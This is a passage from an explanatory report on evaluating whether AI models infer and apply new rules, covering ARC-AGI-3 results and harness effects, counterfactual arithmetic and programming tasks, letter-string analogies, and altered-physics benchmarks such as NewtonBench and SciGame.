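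The models' written reasoning suggests a different problem. In masked-frame prediction, they sometimes noticed that the sequence contradicted the rules they had inferred minutes earlier while exploring, but still used those rules to predict. Warrier and colleagues think the models would do better if they designed better experiments and revised their rules more readily, but the researchers have not tested whether a weakness in either area causes the gap.

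### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which also runs the ARC-AGI-2 contest, has published much more recent results on a larger set of invented environments. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 handmade games played on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo key and a click on any square. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

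Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random play occasionally completes it. Later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones, so they test abilities that the first level does not.

The designers try to make recall useless. They avoid letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and leave players with only very basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check for overlap within the set, the designers ask whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. This test rules out only very similar games. If two equally long solutions share three quarters of their code, the single program is 37.5% shorter, so the games count as different.

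Only 25 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing models that run on their developers' servers, and the foundation guards the last 55 more closely for its contest. The private games are deliberately harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. The foundation based these precautions on experience with its earlier benchmarks. While solving a task from one of them, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for the colours, which the prompt had not mentioned, so material from those benchmarks was probably well represented in its training.

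#### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a, the level score is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap for systems that are much faster than people. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on that level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice, the tester stops a run at five times the human median for a level. Thinking is free, since only moves that affect the game count.

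A level's weight equals its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 counts three times as much. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the total, or about 4.8%. A model could therefore score 0.5% overall by completing only the first level, at human speed, in about one game in ten.

Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them solved all of it. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs for the public games that the average human tester scored 48%.

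### Early failures

At launch in March 2026, the best models scored far below that. On the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 game replays and the models' accompanying reasoning to examine why both models did so badly. AI coding agents compared the reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person checked the findings.

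The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but did not turn this into a rule it could plan with. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had correctly identified two cue-outcome pairings, that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it never derived what they would do in combination.

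Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Because of a small visual resemblance, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks. It then wasted its actions testing rules that only Breakout has.

In the third kind of failure, a model completes a level despite misunderstanding the rules, so its success can be mistaken for understanding. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The first level was forgiving enough for this plan to work, but the second required the player to match shapes and push things, and Opus never recovered from its mistake.

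The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and keep it, while GPT-5.5 generated more hypotheses, often including the right one, but did not settle on any. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, then returned to considering whether the game was Tetris or Frogger. The comparison is not quite even, because GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate run in which it was prompted to describe its thinking more explicitly.

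### What the models were allowed to remember

Scores rose quickly during the summer. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Five days later, OpenAI argued that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty came from the *harness*, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and available actions during a test.

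The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written in its replies. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A full grid has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square, no more than 42 frames would fit, while some later levels take people about 50 actions.

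OpenAI changed both settings without changing the model. It kept the private reasoning, and instead of dropping old messages, it used *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

This casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5. A model that keeps reopening a question it has already answered may be bad at committing to a theory, or it may lack access to the reasoning behind its answer. If the harness treated GPT-5.5 the same way as GPT-5.6 Sol, both explanations fit the replays.

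The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure is for the easier public games. Under the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the public games than on the semi-private ones. In the same article, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responds that he accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers state them, but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

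#### Harnesses that do some of the work

Chollet's distinction matters because a harness can also supply part of the solution. The foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. It is a cue-follower that looks up recorded moves without any model of their effects.

Less extreme cases are harder to judge. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes harnesses that researchers developed on three public games and then tested on the others. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The model could evidently perceive the grid and issue the right commands, but the gain depended on whether the researchers' strategy suited the game.

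*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema. It has the model decide which objects and properties make up a game's state, write the rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan. Schema scored 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 99% with a combination of two Claude models.

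When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and counted the better result in those totals. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% on the same 25 games with three different harnesses. The gain from 38.3% to 95.35% came with extensive guidance on how to infer rules, so it is less clear than with OpenAI's settings how much the model would have done unprompted.

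### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did well without a specialised harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two setups on the semi-private games. In the standard setup, the model carries forward notes that it selects. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves private reasoning between actions and uses compaction. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

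| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning makes a large difference to the score with the standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, the score is unexpectedly higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. This may be because a model with reasoning turned off has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort may do its useful thinking in private reasoning, which is lost.

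The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning can't fully explain the gap. If "none" means no private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had no reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain would have to come from the handling of long histories or some other difference between the two setups.

At max effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, and excluding those who gave up probably makes it harder to beat. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games the systems could solve. Astra's action counts are also too low for it to have relied mainly on trial and error, since trying many possibilities at random uses many actions.

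#### Notes on the rules

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. In one game with parts that rotate and extend, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms. It recorded the length of each mechanism and the coordinates of the button that changed it. In another game, it tracked the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

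This shorthand separates the state of the game from the operations that change it, much as the rule chain for the switch box separates a switch from its effects, so it looks different from a list of what followed each past action. Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it wrote equations for reflections in a game, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

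ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a route-finding program. It later added programs to handle combat, model the guards' patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Together, Astra and its tools closely fit the definition of a world model, because they predict the next state from written rules and check the prediction. The people in the human tests had no such tools, so their results are not a fair comparison for this setup.

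Notes are still weaker evidence than programs that run, because a model can write down a rule and act on something else. A tester could check whether the model uses its notes by changing one rule in them between two turns, for example by swapping the buttons listed for two mechanisms, and seeing whether the next action follows the change. The test would work best under the standard harness, where the notes hold most of what the model carries from one turn to the next.

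### What a low score meant

In Astra's results, the same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter at the same level of effort. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games, so the 36-point gap can't come from an inability to infer the rules. It comes from losing information under the standard harness, or from failing to write it down in time. Like a person who has learned how a switch box works before somebody secretly changes it, the AI lacks evidence that it would have known how to use.

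A better memory might not have let the models of March 2026 solve most of the games. With OpenAI's two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier set, about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Opus 4.6 still scored 0% on one game with a harness that had nearly solved another. A low score in one harness doesn't show whether memory was the limit. Varying what the model can remember while keeping the game the same would help narrow down the cause.

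ARC Prize still keeps the standard harness because it thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and because it wants to compare all models under the same conditions. Those aims are sensible for a contest, but they mean the standard score measures inference and note-taking together. ARC Prize now reports results for both setups.

### How new the games were

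High scores may mean that the rules were less new to the models than to people. ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 with playable games in July 2025, so a developer could have trained later models on similar puzzles without seeing a private game. The Decoder raises this possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format was public.

The evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on another game, which combined its rules in a more unusual way. Ning thinks training on puzzles of this kind would produce such results, though the results don't establish what Anthropic used.

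A model that can state the rules before its first move has not inferred them from play. Testers could check for this with a prior-only baseline, by showing the model only the opening frame and asking it for the rules or the effect of each key. If its answers were right much more often than chance, its score on that game would partly reflect familiarity with the genre. If its answers were wrong, a fast solution would be much better evidence that it had inferred the rules from play.

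The private games still provide some evidence, because their mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones. Even a model with general experience of puzzle games has to work out which rules apply in a new game and which buttons to use. Astra's 99.9% is hard to explain by memorized moves. Much of it may come from a practised routine for finding rules, which people who have played video games also have.

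### Rules that never waver

ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, so even a perfect score leaves a lot untested. In a deterministic game, one observation can show what an action does in a given state. If switch A lit the lamp only half the time, three presses in a row would all fail one time in eight, and a player who gave up on A after three failures would sometimes discard a correct rule. The player would have to decide how many trials are enough, which no ARC-AGI-3 game requires.

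Nothing in the ARC-AGI-3 games changes between moves. Each game has a definite goal and a small set of possible actions, which limits how many explanations a player has to consider. In 25 of AutumnBench's 43 worlds, by contrast, things visibly happen even when the player does nothing, so the player has to separate the effects of its own actions from events that would have happened anyway. Two AutumnBench worlds have a hidden process, such as a timer, that runs without showing on the grid.

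The scoring also leaves a gap, because players only have to win, not predict what an unused button would do or notice that an old rule has stopped working. The player who won a level by "teleporting" shows that someone can pass this kind of test with a wrong rule. AutumnBench tests some of these abilities directly, in worlds that include random events. Running a model like Astra on it, with the model's memory intact and several attempts per problem, would show whether the model can answer questions about a new world that it did not need to answer to win.

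## Familiar tasks with one rule changed and stated

A system can fail at an invented game because it never discovers the rules. If the tester states the rules, the system only has to work out what follows from them. Testers usually state the changed rule when they alter a task that the system already does well, such as addition or chess.

In the scheme of Wu and colleagues, the right answer y depends on an input x and a world w:

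y = f_w(x)

For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. The paper calls w a "world model", but w is part of the task, whereas this report has so far used the term for something inside the system. The *default world* is the set of conditions assumed in most examples of the task in ordinary text.

The tester changes only the world, w. If the new world is no harder, a system that has learned the procedure f in general should do about as well as before, while one whose procedure works only in the default world should do worse.

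### One sum in two bases

In base 9, each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 47 and 25, we start with the right-hand digits, which add up to twelve. That is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The left-hand digits and the carry make seven, so the answer is 73. In base 10, the default, the answer would be 72, so a model that answers 72 has probably ignored the stated base. An answer of 64 would come from some other mistake.

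Some sums have the same answer in base 9 and base 10, so they can't show which base a model is using. For example, 41 + 25 is 66 in both, because neither column reaches nine. If two-digit base-9 numbers are chosen at random, about 24% of the sums are like this, and a model that ignored the base would get them right. One of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, an early version of Claude, scored 99.8% in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9 when it answered without step-by-step prompting. It could hardly have scored so low in base 9 if the test had contained many sums like these.

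Wu and colleagues add a simpler question, the *comprehension check*, which must also have different answers in the two worlds. For example, the number after 48 is 50 in base 9 but 49 in base 10. A model that passes the check and fails the sum has understood the condition well enough to answer an easy question but can't reliably work out the consequences.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Wu and colleagues built 11 tasks and tested four models. The table shows three of GPT-4's results, in per cent, when it was told to think step by step.

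| Task | Changed condition | Default world | Changed world | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |

The chess result is the clearest. GPT-4 had to say whether each of 400 four-move openings was legal. Half were, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 53.6%, which guessing could easily produce. It named the new starting squares correctly every time but could not use them to judge the moves.

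In base 9, GPT-4 also failed some of the check questions, which complicates the comparison. But if a sum took three steps, each as error-prone as a check question, a model that got 90% of the steps right would get about 73% of the sums right, far above GPT-4's 38.6%.

Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's base-9 score to 88.4%. The model could evidently carry out most of the procedure, but stating the rule was often not enough to make it do so.

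### What reasoning models do

These scores are out of date. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every number problem in an experiment that varied the base. The later model, o1-mini, is a *reasoning model*, meaning its developer trained it to write out its working at length before it answers.

Smaller reasoning models still have trouble with longer calculations. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on addition and multiplication of numbers with one to ten digits, in base 10 and base 7. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem. In base-10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems. Larger numbers can't explain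 the difference, since the largest ten-digit number in base 7 is only about 282 million. But multiplication is harder than addition in any base, so the change of base may not explain all of it.

The measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model solved 8% of the problems on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. If it had an 8% chance on every attempt at every problem, we would expect it to solve about 93% within 32 attempts.

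Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found one reason why a model may fail to apply a rule it is able to apply. They tested small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, a larger reasoning model. On sums in unusual bases, these models mostly worked out an answer without checking it. When the researchers made the models' reasoning begin with a word such as "Okay", the models rechecked their steps more often, and accuracy rose by up to 60%. The opening word contains no information about the base, so the low scores could not have come from a complete inability to apply the rule.

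#### A programming language in which plus means minus

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. They gave 11 leading models programs in a small version of C, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables.

In one version, familiar operators exchange meanings. If x is 7 and y is 2, then "x + y" is 5, because "+" now means subtraction. In another version, unfamiliar characters from the Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, and only the supplied rules explain them. Only the first version requires the model to override default meanings, because the new characters have none. A model that does much worse with swapped operators than with the new characters is probably following the default meanings, and not just struggling with unfamiliar notation.

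The best accuracy under the ordinary rules was about 90%. Scores fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules were altered and the programs were more complex. This drop reflects both changes, and a model may lose track of a long program under any rules. The median length is 19 lines for human-written programs and 794 for automatically generated ones. When the models had to write out every step of a program's execution, the best systems got only 35% right.

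*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses the same two alterations but has the model predict whether a program will finish or stop with an error and, if it stops, which rule the program broke. That answer gives the tester more information than a final number because it identifies a particular rule.

#### Overriding an instruction

Reasoning models can also replace a stated condition with a familiar one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) made small changes to well-known competition problems and puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. Models such as o3 and Qwen3-32B applied the familiar solution and so reached wrong conclusions. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the scores of two smaller models trained by reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% when a stated premise contradicted what the models had memorised.

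None of these results comes from the leading models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which worked out how to win nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, would probably have little difficulty with a two-digit sum in a stated base. A model that can run code could also write an interpreter for the altered version of C. It would then have to translate the rules correctly only once, because the computer would apply them at every step.

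### The dispute over reordered alphabets

The most detailed argument about altered rules concerns *letter-string analogies*, such as working out what "i j k l" becomes if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e". Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better on average than 57 university students on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

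However, a language model has seen "l" followed by "m" many times, so it could get this answer by recalling that pair. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore changed the alphabet and printed the new one in the prompt. For example, if "e" and "m" swap places and "f g h i" becomes "f g h j", then "i j k l" should become "i j k e" rather than "i j k m", the answer under the default alphabet.

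They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and made seven alphabets for each number. They also made alphabets out of symbols that aren't letters. People recruited online, 263 in all, solved 14 problems each, and three GPT models solved problems from the same set. On the simplest kind of problem, average accuracy across the ordinary and altered alphabets was:

| Solver | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 75.4% |
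| GPT-3 | 48.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% |

People did about equally well with every alphabet. The models' accuracy fell with the altered alphabets, especially those made of symbols. In two comprehension checks, Lewis and Mitchell asked which letter comes after or before a given one, and the models generally did well.

The gap narrowed on harder problems, such as those that also reversed the order of the letters or put distracting letters between them. With three such complications, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 scored 19.5%. Scores this low leave little room to measure the alphabet's effect.

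#### The counting explanation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to an earlier version of this work and to a similar study by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires working out each letter's position in a list, and that language models are bad at counting, so a model could understand the analogy and still give the wrong letter.

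The test used one thoroughly shuffled alphabet. Some problems required moving one place along it, and others required moving two. GPT-4 answered 300 problems of each kind without tools, and a version that could write and run code answered 60 of each. For comparison, 99 people answered one-place problems and 97 others answered two-place problems.

People did significantly better than GPT-4 when it worked without code. When it used code, it did about as well as people, with no statistically significant difference. GPT-4 used code without being told to, and only to find the letters' positions, so it still had to work out the analogy.

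This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve the analogies once it had a reliable way to look up positions. It is weaker evidence that trouble with counting caused the original failures. The prompt without code asked for the answer alone, whereas with code the model could also write out its reasoning at length, which might have helped even if it had never counted anything. A better comparison would have included a third condition with free reasoning but no code.

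The comprehension checks also cast doubt on the counting explanation. When the step is one, the solver only has to find "l" in the printed alphabet and read the next letter, which the models could usually do when Lewis and Mitchell asked them directly. Counting is a more plausible obstacle when the step is two. GPT-4 without code did worse on those problems, but so did people.

Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure in digit puzzles, where the task is to fill in the missing digit in a grid. GPT-4 scored 81.0% when the gap was in the usual bottom-right corner and 47.7% when it could be anywhere. People scored 71.5% and 77.1%. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine trials. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected its score. A language model usually continues a text from its end, so a gap earlier in the grid may have disrupted a practised way of completing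 it.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Lewis and Mitchell had these GPT models answer directly, as Webb and colleagues had first done with GPT-3, and showed that the models then depended on a familiar format. They did not test reasoning models or ask for step-by-step work. Webb and colleagues showed that a poor direct answer does not rule out the ability to find and apply the rule. Today's reasoning models work more like GPT-4 in the second condition.

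### Whether the changed task is harder for anyone

A model could do worse under a changed rule simply because the task has become harder. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this but acknowledge that they couldn't always. For example, base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10.

Their version of the card game SET has a more serious problem of this kind. In the ordinary game, three cards form a set if, for each attribute such as colour or number, the cards are all the same or all different. Any two cards determine the third. The changed rule requires two cards with the same number and one with a different number. If the first two cards both have the number 1, the third can have 2 or 3, and if they have 1 and 2, the third can have 1 or 2. GPT-4's score fell from 100% to 61%, but some of that fall may be due to having two possible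 cards to look for instead of one, rather than to the default rule.

People's scores can help show whether a changed rule makes a task harder in itself. Wu and colleagues had no such scores and could only suggest that people would adapt given enough time. On the simple problems, Lewis and Mitchell's participants did about equally well with ordinary and reordered alphabets, so reordering evidently doesn't make the task much harder for people. With symbol alphabets and one extra complication, people's accuracy also fell substantially, so the models' failures there are less informative.

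Comparing several changed worlds can also help to separate difficulty from familiarity. These are GPT-4's addition scores, in per cent:

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |

GPT-4 scored much higher in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. The frequency of each base in its training data probably explains at least part of the gap, since programmers use bases 8 and 16, making them much more common in text. Difficulty alone does not obviously explain it, because base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is, and base 11 has fewer digits to learn than base 16.

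It still doesn't show what the model learned from those examples. The model may have stored answers to particular sums or had more practice with the procedure. Wu and colleagues think that reasoning and recitation can occur together, and they found that GPT-4's scores under the default and changed rules tended to rise and fall together as they varied the difficulty.

### Translating back to the default

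A system might also reach a correct answer by converting the changed task into the familiar one, solving that from memory, and converting the answer back. For example, the base-9 numerals "47" and "25" mean forty-three and twenty-three. A model can add these in base 10 to get sixty-six, which is seven nines and three, and write "73" without ever carrying in base 9.

Models sometimes do arithmetic in other bases by converting to base 10. Nguyen and colleagues give examples of reasoning in which a model adds 66 and 50 in base 7 this way, and others in which it carries directly in base 7. Both methods give 146. Some testers treat conversion as the normal method. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks each task down into causes and intermediate steps, and its diagram for base-8 addition includes conversion to base 10 and back.

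A model may also take a related shortcut internally without showing it in its written work. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied "off-by-one addition", in which examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5 imply that 3 + 3 = 7. The task combines ordinary addition with a second step of adding one. The study found an internal mechanism that models use for such two-step tasks and reuse in many others. Its prompts demonstrate the rule without stating it, but a model could apply the same kind of correction to a stated rule.

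Wu and colleagues recognised that a model might solve the familiar version of a task and then convert the answer. In one of their logic tasks, they made the premises false by replacing words, such as "dogs" with "headphones". A model could put "dogs" back and perhaps remember the answer. Another task asked for code that draws an object upside down or on its side, and they banned the command that rotates a finished picture. They also point out that musicians often recall a tune in its usual key before moving it to another. A model that does this could make a mistake in the extra step, but its need for that step may itself show how closely it ties the tune to one key.

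How much this objection matters depends on what the tester wants to show. A system that translates correctly has understood how the two worlds differ and produced an answer it did not need to have stored, which a simple cue-follower cannot do. But its knowledge of what happens in the default world could still be a lookup table.

Some changed rules are much harder than others to translate back into the ordinary ones. In the version of Python that counts list positions from 1, a model might try subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets. This works for lists but fails for dictionaries, where the number in brackets is a label. But the altered version of C with swapped operators is very simple to translate, since a model could swap the symbols back and read the program as ordinary C. The low scores suggest that models didn't do this reliably.

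The switch box shows how a tester could catch a system that only corrects remembered answers. Suppose a turning fan also raised a flag throughout training. The tester now states that the fan turns only while the lamp is dark, and presses A. A system with a lookup table could look up the old row for A and reverse its entry for the fan. It would correctly predict a lit lamp and a still fan, but it would also predict a raised flag, because the flag is raised in the old row. To predict the flag correctly, the system needs the causal rule that the flag depends on the fan, which the table leaves out.

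## Changed physical laws that the system must discover

Some testers don't tell the system how a rule has changed, so it must discover the new rule instead of just applying it. They simulate a world in which a familiar law of physics has been replaced, let the system run experiments there, and ask it for the new law. The answer is usually a formula. Testers can score it by whether it predicts new cases accurately or by whether it is exactly the right formula, and these two scores can differ greatly.

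### How NewtonBench alters a law

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 well-known laws from different areas of physics, including Newton's law of gravitation, Hooke's law for springs and Snell's law for the bending of light. It includes nine altered versions of each law, made by changing exponents, other constants or operations such as addition. An easy version is one or two changes away from the original, and the medium and hard versions each add one or two more. Each of the 108 altered laws appears in three experimental set-ups, which makes 324 tasks.

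Changing an exponent in a law would normally make its units inconsistent. Newton's law of gravitation is F = G m₁m₂ / r², with the force F in newtons, the masses in kilograms and the distance r in metres, so the constant G is in N·m²/kg². If r is raised to the power 1.5 instead, the units no longer match, so Zheng and colleagues replace G with a new constant, G′, in N·m¹·⁵/kg².

In the simplest set-up, the system chooses the masses and the distance and reads off the force. In the others, it must work back from a less direct measurement. For the speed of sound in a gas, for example, it learns how long an echo takes to return from a wall, and the tester supplies the formula linking this time to the speed. The system can run up to 10 rounds of experiments, with up to 20 settings in each.

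### Finding an exponent of 1.5

Suppose two equal masses attract each other with a force of 80 units at a distance of 1 metre. At 4 metres, Newton's law gives 80 / 4² = 5 units, but the system measures 10 because the altered law gives 80 / 4¹·⁵ = 80 / 8. The force shrinks eightfold when the distance grows fourfold, so the exponent is log 8 / log 4 = 1.5. At 16 metres, which the system has not tried, the altered law gives 1.25 units, four times as much as Newton's.

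The measurement at 4 metres would not have been enough by itself. A force of 10 units there also fits an inverse-square law with a constant twice as large, and the system doesn't know the constant in advance.

The system also needs experiments in which the two masses differ. In one of the hard versions, the force depends on (m₁ + m₂)² instead of m₁m₂. If both masses always equal m, these expressions are 4m² and m², and the unknown constant can absorb the factor of 4. A system that only tried equal masses could not tell the two laws apart, however many distances it measured. Raising one mass from 1 to 3 kilograms while the other stays at 1 would distinguish them, because the force triples if it depends on the product and quadruples if it depends on the squared sum.

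*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that keeps several candidate laws and chooses the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If none of the candidates fits well, the program prompts a language model to propose new ones.

On NewtonBench in 2025, GPT-5 found a formula of the right form in 75.9% of its attempts, whether or not the values of the physical constants were correct. It scored 90.3% on easy laws in the simplest set-up and 40.3% on hard laws in the most complex one. Models without training in long reasoning scored below 10% overall. These results are now old. Zheng and colleagues have also published the full list of altered laws, so later models may have trained on those laws.

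Every NewtonBench task uses an altered law, so the scores do not show how much harder the alteration made the task. To measure that, the tester has to run the system on the original law under the same conditions.

### SciGame's paired laws

Zhao and colleagues make this comparison in SciGame, the source of the prior-only scores discussed earlier. It has 20 classic laws and 24 relations from papers published in 2026, each paired with an altered version. In the *discovery* tasks, the system gets no candidate formulas. It submits a formula after seeing no measurements, after seeing four the tester selected, or after running its own experiments until it is confident enough to stop. The instructions warn that the world may not follow familiar laws.

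To score the predictions, Zhao and colleagues divide each error by the error they are willing to tolerate, average the results to get ē, and compute

S = 1 / (1 + ē)

Predictions score 1 if they are perfect and 0.5 if they are off by exactly the tolerance. An attempt is a *weak success* if every test prediction is within tolerance, and a *strict success* if the formula also matches the true one exactly.

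With four selected measurements, Zhao and colleagues report that average strict success on classic laws fell from 58.6% for the originals to zero for the altered versions. The results they list for the nine models average about 52.4% on the originals, but the fall is still very large because no model recovered any altered classic law exactly. They suggest that familiar priors may keep models from accepting the altered laws.

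### Whether familiar laws get in the way

The alternative explanation is that four measurements are too few to identify an unfamiliar law, whatever the system's prior assumptions. Poiseuille's law, one of the 20 classics, gives the flow through a narrow tube from the pressure, the tube's radius and length, and the liquid's viscosity. Even a system restricted to products of powers has to find four exponents and a constant, and four measurements can't determine five unknowns. A model can still get the original law exactly right because it learned in training that the flow grows with the fourth power of the radius.

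Models do seem to depend on this kind of knowledge. With no measurements, the nine models averaged 30% strict success on the original classics, more than half their average with four measurements. We would therefore expect success to fall once the remembered formula stops being correct, even if the memory does no harm.

The altered classics are also more complicated than the originals, because each combines three changes. The altered pendulum law, for example, makes the period depend on the mass of the bob, adds an exponent of 1.2, and includes another term that combines the mass with the length. A system with no prior knowledge of pendulums would probably also fail to find that formula from four measurements.

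The prediction scores show that the models' errors went beyond the exact wording of the formula. With four measurements, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.999 on the original classics and 0.444 on the altered ones. When it could choose its own experiments and run any number of them, its weak success rate on the altered classics rose from 20% to 95%. Astra had the same memory of the original laws in both conditions, so its main problem seems to have been too little evidence.

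Zhao and colleagues also tried eight selected measurements, but only on the recent laws. Astra's weak success on the altered versions was 65.3% with eight measurements, compared with 41.7% with four. Memory of the originals is unlikely to explain the remaining failures, because the originals came from papers published after the model's reported cutoff. When the models chose their own experiments, successful attempts on the recent originals most often took three to six steps, while those on the altered versions mostly took between 9 and 64. This could mean that models are slow to abandon the natural form of a law, or that the altered laws are harder to identify.

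Letting models choose their own experiments doesn't help all of them. GPT-5.6 Terra's weak success rate on the altered recent laws fell from 30.6% with four selected measurements to 5.6% when it chose its own experiments.

#### Choosing between two laws

Four measurements should be plenty for SciGame's *identification* tasks, where the system only has to choose between the original and the altered formula, so a lack of evidence is no longer a good excuse. These are the weak success rates for some of the models on classic laws with four selected measurements, in per cent:

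| Model | Original law in force | Altered law in force |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 96.7 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.0 | 45.0 |
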